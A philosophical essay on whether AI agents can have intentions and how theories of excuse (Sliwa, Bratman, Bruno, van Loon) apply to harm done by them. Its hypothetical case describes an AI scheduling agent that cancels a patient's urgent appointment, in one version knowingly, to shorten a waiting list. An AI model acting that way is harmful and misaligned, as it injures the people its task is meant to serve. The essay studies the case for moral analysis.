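# Whether AI systems can intend to avoid wrongdoing, and whether lacking that intention excuses harm

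## Harm, wrongdoing, excuse and intention

Moral judgement separates three things that ordinary talk runs together: the damage an act does, whether the act was wrong, and whether the person who did it deserves blame. It also depends heavily on intention, meaning what the person was set on doing when she acted. Philosophers developed these ideas for human beings, but companies now also run artificial intelligence (AI) systems that book and cancel appointments, send messages, move money and change files, often with nobody checking each step. Some of what these systems do harms people. Can such a system intend to avoid wrongdoing? If it has no such intention, does that excuse the harm? The common excuse "it didn't mean to" establishes only that the system did not intend harm, which is true even of a rock, and not that the system intended to avoid harm.

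### Harm, wrong and blame

A harm is a setback to someone's interests. Feinberg explains in *Harm and Self-Interest* that a person has an interest in something when she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. She has an interest in her health, for example, because she needs it for whatever else she wants to do, and it is good for her even if she doesn't care about it. Merely wanting something is not enough. A football fan with no money on the match may badly want his team to win, but a defeat disappoints him without harming him. Similarly, a patient probably isn't harmed when the clinic moves her check-up by a day, even if she grumbles about it, but she is harmed if her treatment comes too late.

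Feinberg's own definition is narrower in one respect, because he notes that in the usual legal sense only human beings can invade an interest, though an earthquake or a plague does enormous harm in the ordinary sense. The ordinary sense is better for thinking about machines, because the legal one would rule out harm by software by definition.

A wrong is the violation of a moral obligation that applies to the one who acts. Harm and wrong can each occur without the other. An earthquake can harm thousands of people without wronging anyone. Someone who crosses your field while you are away and leaves no trace does not harm you but still wrongs you, at least where people have a convention of property rights. Healey discusses harmless trespasses of this kind.

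Someone accused of wrongdoing because of a harm they did might offer a justification, an excuse or an exemption. *The Power of Excuses*, by Paulina Sliwa, gives an example of each. A justification shows that the act was permissible in the circumstances. If a villain threatens to kill a woman's child unless she compliments his hideous sweater, the threat makes her lie permissible, so she needs no excuse. An excuse grants that the act was wrong but changes or lessens the blame for it, as when you are washing up carefully and your housemate's favourite mug slips out of your soapy hand. An exemption shows that the person lacked, temporarily or permanently, the capacities that make moral obligations apply, which Sliwa lists as a grip on reality, knowledge of right and wrong, and self-control. A sleepwalker who treads on your foot hurts you, but nobody expects sleepwalkers to watch where they step,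 and on Sliwa's view he has not wronged you. The distinction goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*.

The same words can exempt someone or merely excuse them. "She's just a child" exempts a three-year-old who blurts out a secret, but it can also excuse a child who meant well and did not foresee what would follow. People could easily shift between these two meanings when they say "it's only a machine." An excuse, in this sense, is a fact about the case rather than a statement someone makes. Someone who pleads tiredness has an excuse only if her tiredness actually lessens the blame, and a chatbot's apology after a blunder does not establish whether it has an excuse.

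In *What Is an Excuse?*, Kelly argues that blame includes not only resentment and indignation but also disappointment, lowered expectations, a demand for an explanation or an apology, and even breaking off a relationship, provided the response expresses moral criticism of the person. She thinks blame implies that the person is morally unreliable because of something lasting in their character or dispositions. Judging the person is therefore separate from judging the act. If one person steals to pay for a sick child's treatment and another steals to buy video games, both act wrongly, but most people would blame the second more. Excuses of this kind come in degrees. The criminal law recognises few of them as full defences (duress, some mistakes, a narrow form of insanity) and mostly leaves a defendant's character and circumstances to sentencing.

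Sliwa argues that you can be responsible for a wrong without being to blame for it. If your housemate's mug slips from your hand and breaks, nobody should resent you, but you owe her an apology and perhaps a new mug. You would owe her neither if someone else had broken it. Sliwa concludes that you are responsible for an excused wrong, though in a different way than if you were to blame. R. Jay Wallace, whose view Sliwa takes to be the received one, holds that an excuse shows you were not responsible, because you did not really violate an obligation.

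Wallace thinks that moral obligations govern choices, so there is no violation without a relevant choice. Sliwa thinks they govern actions, and she appeals to promises, which create obligations. A partner who promised to *choose* to collect the child from nursery, but would not promise to collect the child, would rightly arouse suspicion. If Wallace is right, a system that makes no choices cannot do wrong. If Sliwa is right, it might still be able to, but someone would have to show that it acts and that it is not exempt.

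### Intentions, desires and goals

*Towards a convincing account of intention* (Conradie, 2014) begins with a man who reverses out of his driveway and runs over a toddler. In one version, he cries out that it was an accident. In another, he explains that the child's parents killed his daughter and that he intended to avenge her. The car moves the same way in both versions, but we judge the man very differently.

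The most influential account of what an intention is comes from Bratman (1984), who argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that people are planning creatures and that intentions are the elements of their plans. On this account, people settle in advance what they will do, and their plans then organize their conduct over time and allow them to coordinate with others. Bratman (1987) developed this into a full theory, in which plans are partial and people fill in the details as they go.

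A desire, unlike an intention, does not settle what you will do. You can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that you can't do both, but you can't rationally intend both, since no plan that fits your beliefs could contain the two. Even a person's strongest desire falls short of an intention, on Bratman's theory as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) presents it, because it need not commit her to act. An intention controls conduct, tends to persist without fresh deliberation, and informs reasoning about means. The difference affects what an onlooker can infer. Sliwa points out that if you see a colleague out for a run, you may conclude that she does not at this moment intend to be at her desk writing, but not that she doesn't want to be.

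The gap between an intention and a goal is harder to see, and it matters more for machines, since engineers talk about a system's goals all the time. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each has a target that is hard to hit, with a reward for hitting it. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets: if he is about to, the machines shut down. Trying for each is still sensible, because it raises his chance of hitting one. Suppose he hits target 1 through skill, in just the way he was trying to. He surely hit it intentionally. But if he also intended to hit it, then he intended to hit target 2 as well, because he was trying just as hard for that one. It would be irrational to hold two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together, and he was not being irrational. So he was aiming at target 1 without, strictly, intending to hit it.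 He intended something like giving each game a try.

Other philosophers resist this view. Hugh McCann objected that it posits too many intention-like states. Richard Holton introduced "partial" intentions, and a person can hold competing ones towards the same end without being irrational. Ginet, reviewing Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), sees no need for them. He argues that a man who does not know which way a pair of double doors opens, and who pushes one while pulling the other, fully intends to do both and to get through by one or the other. The fairly modest lesson here is that something can steer behaviour towards an outcome even if that outcome lacks the settled place in a plan that an intended outcome has.

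Foreseeing an outcome is different from intending it. Bratman's marathon runner knows that the race will wear down his sneakers, but he doesn't intend to wear them down. He works out how to reach the track by nine, but gives no thought to how to wear down his shoes. If the shoes are a family heirloom and he notices the damage as he runs, though, most of us would say he wears them down intentionally. So a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it, and anyone judging a harm can mistake one for the other.

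Intentions also differ in timing. Intending to start the car later today is a future-directed intention, and intending to start it now is a present-directed one. Future-directed intentions include plans for next week and standing policies, such as never repeating gossip. A present-directed intention guides the act itself, unless the person revises it. Holton observes that a plan normally becomes a present-directed intention simply because time passes. Sometimes, though, it doesn't. Bratman describes intending to stop at the bookstore on the way home while knowing that, once on his bike, he tends to go into "automatic pilot". If he rides past the shop, he had the plan, but it did not guide what he did. Sliwa, whose theory explains excuses in terms of morally adequate intentions, means the present-directed kind, because she is concerned with the wrongdoer's motivation at the moment of action.

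Unlike Bratman, some philosophers inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe deny that intention is a state of mind. They treat intending as already being engaged in an action. But Bratman's account identifies intentions by their role in planning and conduct, so it at least lets us ask whether anything in a machine plays that role.

### How a language model comes to act

Many AI agents run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model contains billions of numbers, called weights, and training the model means adjusting them.

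In the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After a great deal of this, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires a lot of information about the world, including hospitals and what people call right and wrong. At this stage, though, the procedure does not score the model on achieving anything in the world.

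In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task many times. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from people comparing answers, from another model that predicts those people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Developers choose what to reward, but they do not write an instruction such as "look after the patients" into the weights, and they would not know where in the weights to put one.

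Developers turn the model into an agent by wrapping ordinary software around it. The software gives the model an instruction and a description of some tools, such as a calendar it can search and change. When the model writes a request in the right format, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is finished. Many models also write out some working, known as a reasoning trace, before they act.

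In a conventional scheduling program, an engineer can find the line of code that sets what the program minimises. A learned agent, meaning a system that acts toward ends and whose behaviour comes from training, has no such line for its aims, and its weights are not labelled. The training rewards narrow down the possible aims but do not identify a single one. If a model was rewarded for patient schedules that drew few complaints, it might aim to serve patients or merely to avoid complaints, and both aims would have scored the same unless a training task distinguished them. The instruction does not identify the aim either, because it is only more text that the model processes. Anyone who wants to know what the system was aiming at therefore has to infer it.

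### The cancelled appointment

In the following hypothetical case, the harm stays fixed while everything else varies. A hospital instructs its AI scheduling agent to shorten a waiting list, and the agent cancels a patient's urgent appointment. Her condition worsens while she waits, and she suffers lasting damage that treatment on the scheduled day would have prevented.

- Version 1: the patient's record wrongly carried the label "routine". The agent read the label and cancelled.
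- Version 2: the record carried the label "urgent". The agent read it and cancelled anyway, because that shortened the list.
- Version 3: the agent had read that the case was urgent and had marked the appointment to be kept. A software fault dropped the mark, and the appointment went with the others.
- Version 4: the system is a simple optimiser, a program that tries out arrangements of bookings and keeps whichever gives the shortest list. It represents nothing about patients' needs.

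Words like "read", "marked" and "because" describe what the software did and which inputs affected its output, and leave open whether it understood or intended anything. If the agent were a human clerk, most people would immediately have a view about the first three versions, but version 4 is hard to adapt to a human clerk.

Anyone judging the case needs to take the questions in order, because the answer to a later one usually depends on the answers to the earlier ones.

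1. Was it a wrong? The patient suffered a harm in every version. That makes the cancellation a wrong only if it violated an obligation and nothing justified it (the slot might have gone to someone in greater danger). With a machine there is a further difficulty, which is whether any obligation applied to the system itself or only to the hospital and the people who built and ran the thing. If none applied to the system, it has an exemption, and the question of excusing it never comes up.
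2. Could the system intend? If nothing in it does the work of an intention, there is no point in asking which intentions it had.
3. Did it intend, on this occasion, to avoid the wrong? Being able to is not the same as having done so. Versions 2 and 3 could involve the same model with the same weights.
4. What went wrong? A false label, a lost mark and an aim with no room for the patient all end in the same empty slot in the calendar.
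5. What follows? Part of this is about blame, if blaming a machine makes sense. Part of it is about what someone now owes the patient, who that someone is, and whether the hospital should go on running the system. And if the system had no intention to avoid wrongdoing, the judge must decide whether that lack counts in its favour, counts against it, or shows that it was never the right thing to put on trial.

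## How a good intention excuses a wrong

People offer an odd assortment of things as excuses: a bad night's sleep, a deadline, a crying baby, poverty, a threat, not having known. It isn't obvious what these have in common, and the legal philosopher Victor Tadros thinks there is probably no general theory of them to be had. Sliwa disagrees. In *The Power of Excuses* she argues that every excuse shows the same thing, namely that a wrong did not reflect the lack of a morally adequate present-directed intention. A morally adequate intention is one that is a good enough plan when you measure it against a moral goal. She calls her view the Good Intention Account. (Her manuscript once has "Moral Intention Account", but she means the same view.)

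### Why not obligation or character?

Sliwa calls Wallace's view the Obligation Account because, on this view, an excused person violated no obligation. She grants that it easily explains why excuses shield people from blame, since without a violation there is nothing to blame them for. Wallace has in mind obligations that govern choices, so he can explain excuses in two ways. The person may have made no choice, because someone pushed her, or she may have made a different choice from the one she seemed to make. A person acting under a threat doesn't simply choose to do the thing, but chooses to do it rather than suffer the threatened harm, and our obligations may permit that choice.

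Sliwa thinks neither explanation describes an excuse. Suppose a murderer drugs you, wraps your fingers round a gun and pulls the trigger. You made no choice, but it would be odd to say you have an excuse for the killing, because you didn't kill anybody. If you did choose and your choice was permissible, you have a justification. Wallace can't easily account for someone who acts impermissibly and still has an excuse. Sliwa describes a witness who gives in to police intimidation and testifies falsely, so that an innocent person is convicted. The threats were serious, but less serious than years in prison, so she shouldn't have given in. Most of us would still blame her less than if she had lied for money. Wallace also has trouble explaining why tiredness can be an excuse, because being tired doesn't change what you owe people or stop you acting intentionally.

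The Character Account holds that a wrong act is excused if it does not show a defect of character. The idea goes back to David Hume, and the philosopher Richard Brandt gave it its modern form. It at least keeps the judgement of the act separate from the judgement of the person. But an excuse has to apply to a particular act, and a character trait is a pattern across many occasions. If you have betrayed my secret, for example, the fact that you are usually discreet does little to excuse you.

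Holly Smith therefore narrowed the idea to the motive behind the particular act. On her view, an excuse blocks the inference from a wrongful act to a reprehensible motive. Sliwa gives counterexamples in both directions. Sara's colleague provokes her with obnoxious remarks until she pours her coffee into his lap. At that moment she wants to scald him, which is a reprehensible motive, but the provocation may excuse her to some extent. A student who cheats on an exam to avoid disappointing her parents and a friend who gives a false alibi out of loyalty have no reprehensible motive, but neither has an excuse.

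Sliwa concludes that an excuse requires a morally adequate motive, and that the absence of a bad one is not enough. The cheating student bore nobody any ill will, but that does not excuse her. On this view, a machine's lack of ill will would not be enough to excuse it either.

### From the act to the intention

Sliwa builds her account on an inference from action to intention. If you catch a student cheating, you can infer that she was not acting on an intention to be truthful, because if she had been, she would not have cheated. You can't infer that she has no desire to be honest, since people often act against their desires.

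1. A present-directed intention controls what a person does. Unless she revises it, it leads her to act.
2. So a person with a morally adequate present-directed intention will normally do what she ought.
3. This person did wrong. Normally, then, she lacked such an intention.
4. But people have limited knowledge, limited coordination and limited self-control, and any of these can make someone with an adequate intention do wrong.
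5. An excuse is a consideration that traces the wrong to a limitation of this sort, and so blocks the inference in step 3.

The intention has to be present-directed because nothing else is tied closely enough to conduct for the inference to work. You can resolve never to repeat gossip and still repeat some, so having made the resolution is no excuse. You can also have a desire without acting on it, like the colleague who is out for a run and still wants to be writing. Sliwa thinks that conflicting present-directed intentions, by contrast, would leave you stuck until you dropped one, because intentions do not come in strengths as desires do, so neither could outweigh the other.

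In her simplest example, Jones stirs a spoonful of poison into Smith's tea, with every reason to think it is sugar. He has an excuse, because his intention to sweeten the tea is innocent and the poisoning reflects only his ignorance of what the powder was. He would have no excuse if he had taken the packet from the bathroom cupboard without looking at the label. He would still be ignorant and mean Smith no harm, but his ignorance would reflect the lack of an intention to check the label so as not to endanger anyone. He would also have no excuse if he thought the powder might be poison and chose not to find out, because he would be knowingly risking Smith's life.

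So "I didn't mean to" may be true and still not excuse a wrong. The intention that matters sometimes comes before the harm. While stirring the tea, careless Jones and innocent Jones intend the same thing, but they differ in what they intended when they picked up the packet. Anyone applying the account therefore has to trace the ignorance back to its source and ask the same question there.

### How good does the intention have to be?

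Jones was wrong about a powder, but people can also be wrong about morality itself, and here our reactions seem to conflict. Sliwa imagines a fervent Nazi who reports a Jewish family to the Gestapo, believing that it is her moral duty. Her sincerity doesn't move us at all. Sliwa also imagines an overworked emergency doctor who has to choose quickly between two treatments for a stroke patient. One carries less risk of death, and the other promises a better life afterwards. The doctor gives slightly more weight to survival and picks the more invasive treatment. Suppose that this is a moral mistake because she should have given more weight to the patient's quality of life. Most people would be lenient with her because she was trying to do what was best for the patient. The Nazi was also trying to do right, so we need to explain why that doesn't count in her favor.

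Sliwa's answer depends on what an intention contains. You can't act on an intention to go to Japan without some idea of how to get there, such as flying from Heathrow to Tokyo on the 16:30. An intention therefore has an overall goal and a set of steps, and you can assess it as a plan by asking how well it serves a goal. That goal need not be the planner's own. You could ask how well the trip to Japan serves the goal of reducing your carbon footprint, even if you never considered it. Plans can be more or less adequate, and an adequate plan can still fail. Taking the train to Heathrow is a reasonable plan even on the day an accident closes the line, whereas taking the Eurostar to Japan could never work.

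You assess whether an intention is morally adequate by measuring the whole plan against a moral goal, such as doing the right thing or treating all persons with humanity. The Nazi's full intention is something like doing the right thing *by* ridding her community of Jews. That could never be a way of doing the right thing, so her plan is inadequate despite its overarching goal. The doctor has a sound goal and a sensible way of pursuing it. She considers the right facts about each treatment and goes wrong only at the last step, when she weighs them. Her intention is adequate on the whole, though not completely, and she has an excuse. Sliwa contrasts her with a cynical doctor who has no excuse because she picks the same treatment in order to charge more.

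Sliwa leaves it to moral theory to determine which moral goal is relevant and how adequate an intention must be to excuse a wrong, and she doubts that anyone could write down a formula. She sees it as a strength of her account that it explains why people can agree on all the facts about someone's motives and still disagree about the excuse. Suppose you say that your meddling relative is only trying to help. I agree that he is, but I think the adequate intention would have been to stay out of it. The account seems to describe such quarrels correctly, but this also means that no one can use it to settle a case without supplying a moral standard.

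Moral dilemmas are an easier case. If both of your options are wrong, you will do wrong whatever you intend. The wrong then reflects your options rather than a lack in your intention, unless you got into the dilemma through negligence or recklessness.

### Snapping and giving in

A tired parent who shouts at her toddler, or a stressed man who is sharp with a colleague, usually knows they shouldn't, so ignorance can't be the excuse. Sliwa thinks that when tiredness, stress or fear excuses someone, it does so by making them lose self-control, which she defines as the ability to act on one's present intentions despite contrary desires.

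Sliwa distinguishes snapping despite an intention to be patient from weakness of will, which she follows Holton in defining as revising an intention one should have kept. J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who started the modern discussion of excuses, described taking two portions of ice cream at High Table when there was only one for each guest. He pointed out that he did not lose control of himself, since one can succumb to temptation calmly and "even with finesse". By the time the weak-willed diner reaches for the second portion, he has given up his intention to take only one and formed a new intention. He therefore lacks the morally adequate intention and has no excuse. The person who snaps still intends to be patient, but that intention no longer guides what she does.

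It can be hard to tell from the outside whether someone has really lost self-control. Holton and Stephen Shute suggest that real loss of self-control should affect everything that self-control normally governs, including a person's concern for her own interests. By this test, someone who puts on gloves before picking up a hammer, to avoid leaving fingerprints, has not lost control.

One objection is that the parent could have kept her temper at home, since she would have kept it in public. Sliwa replies that how much effort you are capable of depends on your circumstances, including whether you are being watched. She also distinguishes the gradual erosion of self-control from its sudden loss. A balloon similarly stretches for a long time and then bursts. A person may be at fault for the erosion. If the parent picked the fight, drank too much or didn't leave the room when she could have, losing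 her temper excuses her no more than not reading the label excuses Jones. But if a teething baby kept her up all night, the erosion isn't her fault.

The inference from a wrong to a missing intention depended on the claim that present-directed intentions control action. But Sliwa also says that Sara can intend to keep her cool while she is pouring the coffee. It is hard to see how an intention that controls action can be intact while the agent acts against it. And if Sara's can be, then the Nazi could seemingly have an intact intention to treat all persons with humanity that simply had no effect. Sliwa replies that two conflicting present-directed intentions would have paralysed the Nazi.

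That answer works only if control means something weaker than step 1 suggests: an intention controls what a person does as long as her self-control is working. The two cases then differ. Sara's intention to keep her cool was defeated by a desire, not a rival intention, at a moment when her ability to plan had failed altogether. The Nazi can still plan, and she is carrying out a plan. Sliwa also has to say that Sara poured the coffee intentionally without intending to. She accepts this, and agrees with Bratman that it is possible to do something intentionally without intending to do it.

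The account is coherent on this reading, but it makes excuses hard to verify. On Sliwa's view, whether Sara has an excuse depends on whether she kept her intention or dropped it half a second before pouring, and the pouring itself doesn't show which. The evidence has to come from elsewhere: whether her other restraints failed along with her politeness, how she had been behaving up to then, and perhaps whether she was horrified when she saw what she had done. Sliwa makes a similar point about pleas that an act was "out of character". Such a plea is not itself an excuse, but it expresses confidence that there is one, because someone who reliably acts on good intentions probably had a good intention this time too.

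### What an excuse leaves behind

Even a good excuse doesn't let everyone carry on as if nothing had happened. Sliwa calls what remains *moral residue*. It includes feelings that are still fitting, such as sorrow, regret or disappointment, and duties that the wrongdoer still has, such as explaining, apologising and making amends. For example, you still owe your housemate an apology for her broken mug. Sliwa thinks that responsibility best explains this residue, so she calls excuses "responsibility-modifiers" because they change how a person is responsible without cancelling the responsibility.

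Sliwa's hardest case comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver kills a child who runs into the road, although his brakes are in order, he is under the speed limit and he is paying attention. Sliwa argues that the driver is responsible for the death, and not just an unlucky cause of it. Many others helped to cause it, including the employer who chose the route and the firm that built the lorry, but nobody expects them to feel what the driver feels, because he killed the child and they didn't. She adds that our obligation is not to kill people, which is stricter than an obligation not to kill them carelessly or on purpose, so the driver did wrong. His excuse makes sorrow fitting instead of remorse, and it entitles him to pity where a reckless driver would deserve resentment, but an apology to the family would still be appropriate.

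If all excuses leave some of the wrong's effects in place, some presumably leave more than others. In *Excuse without Exculpation*, Sliwa (2020) argues that every wrong has a "normative footprint", the changes it makes to what people owe one another and may feel about one another. The wrongdoer acquires duties of repair and may be required to feel ashamed. The victim may become entitled to be angry and, if the wrong is serious enough, to withdraw her trust or end the friendship. An excuse shrinks this footprint, and a stronger excuse shrinks it more. A crippling migraine, for example, is a better excuse for missing a friend's birthday party than a slight headache. You can compare the same wrong with and without the excuse, but you can't put numbers on the difference. Some comparisons between different wrongs make no sense, such as whether Jan is more to blame for his divorce than Marie is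 for mishandling a project at work.

She also uses that comparison to decide what excuses a wrong. Anna, a journalist, is about to travel to a war zone and wonders whether she may be evasive with her family about where she is going. She asks a friend whose judgement she has good reason to trust. In one version, the friend wrongly tells her that it is permissible, and Anna deceives her family. In a second, the friend correctly tells her that it would be lying, and Anna does it anyway. Her family may feel more betrayed in the second version, because she knew better, and she owes them a more serious apology, so ignorance about morality can lessen blame. In a third version, somebody secretly drugs Anna, and she deceives her family during a psychotic episode. Once they know that, it would be inappropriate for them to insist on an apology, whereas the badly advised Anna owes them one, so moral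 ignorance doesn't remove blame altogether.

Sliwa argues against two views. Elizabeth Harman thinks that moral ignorance makes a wrongdoer more to blame, since he fails both to see the moral reasons and to act on them. Gideon Rosen thinks that a person whose moral ignorance is not his own fault is blameless, even if he is an ancient slaveholder. Sliwa deliberately avoids examples like slaveholders and Mafia killers because people find it very hard to set aside what they know when they judge somebody who doesn't know it, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Someone who feels sure that the slaveholder is to blame may not believe that he didn't know. This caution seems fair, but it also means that we can't learn from Anna's small deception how much ignorance mitigates a great evil, and Sliwa doesn't claim that we can.

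She goes on to say the same of ignorance about plain facts, which most philosophers think removes blame entirely. In an example of Rosen's, an investigator, Goldberg, examines the evidence scrupulously and accuses Himmelfarb of embezzlement, but a malicious colleague has framed Himmelfarb. Sliwa imagines that Himmelfarb goes to prison as a result. She thinks Goldberg needn't feel ashamed or pay compensation, but he ought to feel deep regret and do what he can to get Himmelfarb out. She concludes that he is partly to blame. In the earlier paper she accepted that the lorry driver was not blameworthy, so long as that meant only that nobody should resent him. In the later one she measures blame by the whole footprint, so anyone who has amends to make is to blame a little. The change looks largely verbal, insofar as she prescribes much the same treatment for both men. Still, it is a reason to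 ask what an excuse removes, such as resentment or a duty to pay, before arguing about whether it removes "blame".

### Threats, beliefs and caring

Someone threatens to harm your child unless you steal a stranger's wallet. You calmly work out the risks and steal it, in full control and knowing exactly what you are doing. Sliwa says the threat doesn't excuse you, because a threat excuses only if it disturbs your reasoning or your self-control. She thinks your case feels different from ordinary theft because, with your child in danger, taking the wallet was probably permissible, in which case you have a justification rather than an excuse.

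This is convincing when the threat is terrible and the theft is small, but less so when the threat is not quite bad enough to justify the act. *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* (Bruno 2022) describes a grocer, Dudley, whom gangsters threaten to beat up unless he fires an employee and hires one of their relatives. The employee is excellent, and he and his family will suffer badly if he loses the job. Dudley fires the employee the next day on a pretext. Since he had time to plan this, it is hard to say that he "snapped". If the firing was wrong, then on Sliwa's account he seems to have no excuse, but most people would blame him less than an employer who did the same thing on a whim. Sliwa herself says in the later paper that the strength of coercion can depend on what is at stake for the person coerced. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a threat matters only through its effect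 on someone's reasoning or self-control.

John Gardner, a philosopher of law, thinks instead that a person has an excuse when she justifiably but falsely believes that her action is justified. Innocent Jones fits this account well. Sliwa objects that some excuses work by preventing a person from reaching any justified belief. Someone who gets a difficult decision wrong because she was put under enormous stress can plead the stress without claiming that her conclusion was reasonable. Gardner says that a lost temper can be reasonable if the anger behind it was. Sliwa replies that he may be right about anger, but that nausea, hunger and tiredness also excuse, and they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. She agrees with Holton and Shute that losing self-control is never reasonable but can happen to a reasonable person.

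Morgan (2025) argues in *The Power of Care* that people sometimes have an excuse even when their intention was neutral or bad. In his view, they are excused because they cared as they ought to.

Neutral intentions are perhaps not much of a problem for Sliwa. Innocent Jones intends to sweeten the tea without any thought about morality, but she can judge his intention against a moral goal he never had in mind, and it passes. An adequate intention doesn't have to be noble, despite the name of her account. Bad intentions are harder for her to handle. Suppose a spiteful Jones tries to ruin Smith's tea with salt, but the salt cellar contains poison through no fault of his own. He has no excuse for spoiling the tea, but surely he has some excuse for the poisoning. Sliwa could judge his plan against the narrower goal of not endangering anyone's life, which it meets well enough, but then she seems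 to be choosing the goal to suit the verdict. The explanation is simpler if care is what matters, because spiteful Jones cared too little about Smith's pleasure but enough about Smith's life.

Caring isn't enough to excuse someone, because a person can care about a friend and still betray her, just as the cheating student may really want to be honest. The care has to be of the right amount and show in the act. How care relates to moral ignorance is also disputed. Miller, in *Can Morally Ignorant Agents Care Enough?*, describes philosophers who argue that moral ignorance never excuses, because it always reflects too little care about what matters morally. If they are right, Morgan's account would deny an excuse to the emergency doctor, whom Sliwa describes as genuinely caring about her patients. Otherwise, Morgan and Sliwa may agree about her.

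Sliwa and Morgan both make an excuse depend on something the wrongdoer had, whether an intention or a concern, but Kelly does not. She considers people who do wrong on purpose and with real disregard for others, but whom we still hesitate to blame fully. Her examples include a prisoner who brutalises another so as not to look weak, and a child who is mistreated by a parent and bullies another child in turn. Kelly thinks that fairness makes compassion appropriate in these cases, and that compassion tempers the blame. The prisoner need not have had any morally adequate intention that went astray. If Kelly is right about him, someone who lacked such an intention can still have an excuse, but it would come from the unfairness of expecting the intention of him, not from the lack of it.

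### Does the excused act stay wrong?

Sliwa says that an excuse leaves both the wrongness of the act and the person's responsibility in place. In *The Grounds of Excuses*, van Loon (2023) asks what the excuse then changes. On a common view, a person is blameworthy if and only if her act was morally objectionable and she was responsible for it. If the act wasn't objectionable, she has a justification rather than an excuse. Van Loon agrees with Sliwa that an excuse presupposes responsibility, since otherwise there would be nothing to excuse. But if both conditions hold, she is still blameworthy. Kelly seems to add a third condition, that it was reasonable to expect the person to have moral motives. Van Loon thinks this condition reduces to the other two. The expectation was unreasonable either because she could do no better, which bears on her responsibility, or because a different standard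 applied to her, which bears on whether the act was objectionable.

Van Loon makes a similar complaint about Sliwa. She says the lorry driver's lack of any malign intention makes the killing less objectionable, so he has a partial justification. She thinks the provoked attacker in a bar has one too.

But van Loon's notion of moral objectionability is broad. On her list, an act can be objectionable because it violates a norm, does great harm, comes from ill will or is negligent. Conduct can easily stop being objectionable in one of these ways and remain so in another. If Sliwa is right that there is an obligation not to kill, the driver violated it, but without ill will or negligence. Calling that a partial justification hides the fact that his care and attention did nothing to make the killing permissible.

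Van Loon's own solution, the "Excuser View", looks for excuses in the excuser rather than the wrongdoer. On this view, to excuse someone is to opt out of blaming her, for reasons of one's own. If Dana says something deliberately cutting to her sibling Erin, Erin may excuse her just because Erin finds blame counterproductive. Van Loon admits that this allows some strange excuses. If Gabe kicks Helena in the shin, Helena may excuse him because they support the same basketball team, or because yesterday was cloudy. Van Loon mostly accepts this because the choice is Helena's. She also accepts that, on her view, excusing differs from forgiving only in how much work it takes. The view may describe what victims are free to do, but it doesn't help someone who has to judge a case on behalf of others and wants to know whether anything about Gabe should lessen the blame.

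Bruno questions the other half of Sliwa's claim, that the act stays wrong. He challenges the idea of a full excuse, in which someone does wrong but is not at all to blame. He starts from an example of Frank Jackson's. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of the other two will cure it completely and the other will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. A conscientious doctor would give drug A, even though she knows it isn't the best of the three. So what Jill ought to do seems to depend on her evidence, not on facts she has no access to. If that is true in general, then innocent Jones was justified in stirring in the powder, because he had every reason to think it was sugar. He doesn't need an excuse, because he did nothing wrong.

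Bruno treats fear in the same way. Conchita, a doctor with a severe phobia of spiders, has to stop a patient's seizure, but a spider is sitting on the vial of the drug she needs. Suppose another cabinet holds a weaker drug that will prevent brain damage but leave the patient with sore muscles for a few days. Surely she may give the weaker drug, and would be irresponsible to ignore her phobia and risk giving nothing. Without the phobia, settling for the weaker drug would be wrong. So the phobia changes what she is permitted to do, though it was supposed to affect only how much we blame her.

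Sliwa can accept some of this, because Bruno says his argument doesn't rule out excuses that merely lessen blame, and she thinks all excuses are of that sort. But she can't accept that Jones and the lorry driver did no wrong. Her argument from moral residue doesn't settle whether they did, because she concedes in a footnote that even someone who acted justifiably may owe an explanation and an apology. Residue might show that the driver is responsible for the death, but it can't by itself show that he violated an obligation.

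Bruno and Sliwa disagree most sharply about lost self-control. Bruno relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has an obligation to do what she cannot do. His example is Emily, a kindergarten teacher who has slept badly and screams at a child who throws a toy at her. If she could not stop herself, then by this principle the scream was not a wrong, though she may have done wrong earlier by not stepping outside to calm down. Sliwa also describes snapping as a state in which the intention cannot guide the action, so to call the scream a wrong, she has to reject or limit the principle. She also holds that temporarily lacking the capacity for self-control exempts a person from all moral obligations, so she needs a line between the teacher who snaps and the sleepwalker. She insists that tired and stressed people still have obligations, but she doesn't say where to draw that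 line.

The disagreement matters to the person who was harmed. Suppose a hospital clerk cancels an urgent appointment because the record was wrongly marked "routine", through no fault of hers. If Sliwa is right, the clerk has wronged the patient and owes the patient an apology for what she did, though she has a strong excuse. If Bruno is right that obligations depend on evidence, the clerk did what she ought to have done, and the patient's complaint is against whoever mislabelled the record.

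## Whether a trained system can have intentions

Sliwa's account can excuse an AI system only if the system can have a present-directed intention. This looks easy to check for *belief-desire-intention* programs, which engineers were designing along the lines of Bratman's theory by the 1990s. Such a program keeps explicit records of the facts, the outcomes it favours and the outcomes it is committed to, and derives its actions from them. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* that an investigator can read this kind of program's intentions directly from its code. If the hospital's scheduler worked this way, it might have an entry committing it to keep a certain patient's appointment, and an engineer could check whether that entry was still there when the appointment vanished. A learned agent has no such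 entry, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues instead measure how well its behaviour serves an outcome.

The contrast with learned agents is smaller than it looks, though. If an entry in a list labeled "intentions" counts as an intention, this is because of how the program uses it, not because of the label. The program keeps the entry until the job is done or becomes impossible, searches for ways to do the job, and blocks bookings that conflict with it. You can ask whether anything in a learned agent has the same functions, but nobody knows in advance where to look or whether a single state has all of them.

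### Four marks of an intention

In Bratman's theory, intentions have four marks: stability, control over conduct, settling on means, and the exclusion of incompatible options. In *Intention-like Representations in Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams compares two kinds of internal state in language models with five properties of intentions. He finds that the states resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human ones in important ways. It therefore makes sense to consider each mark separately.

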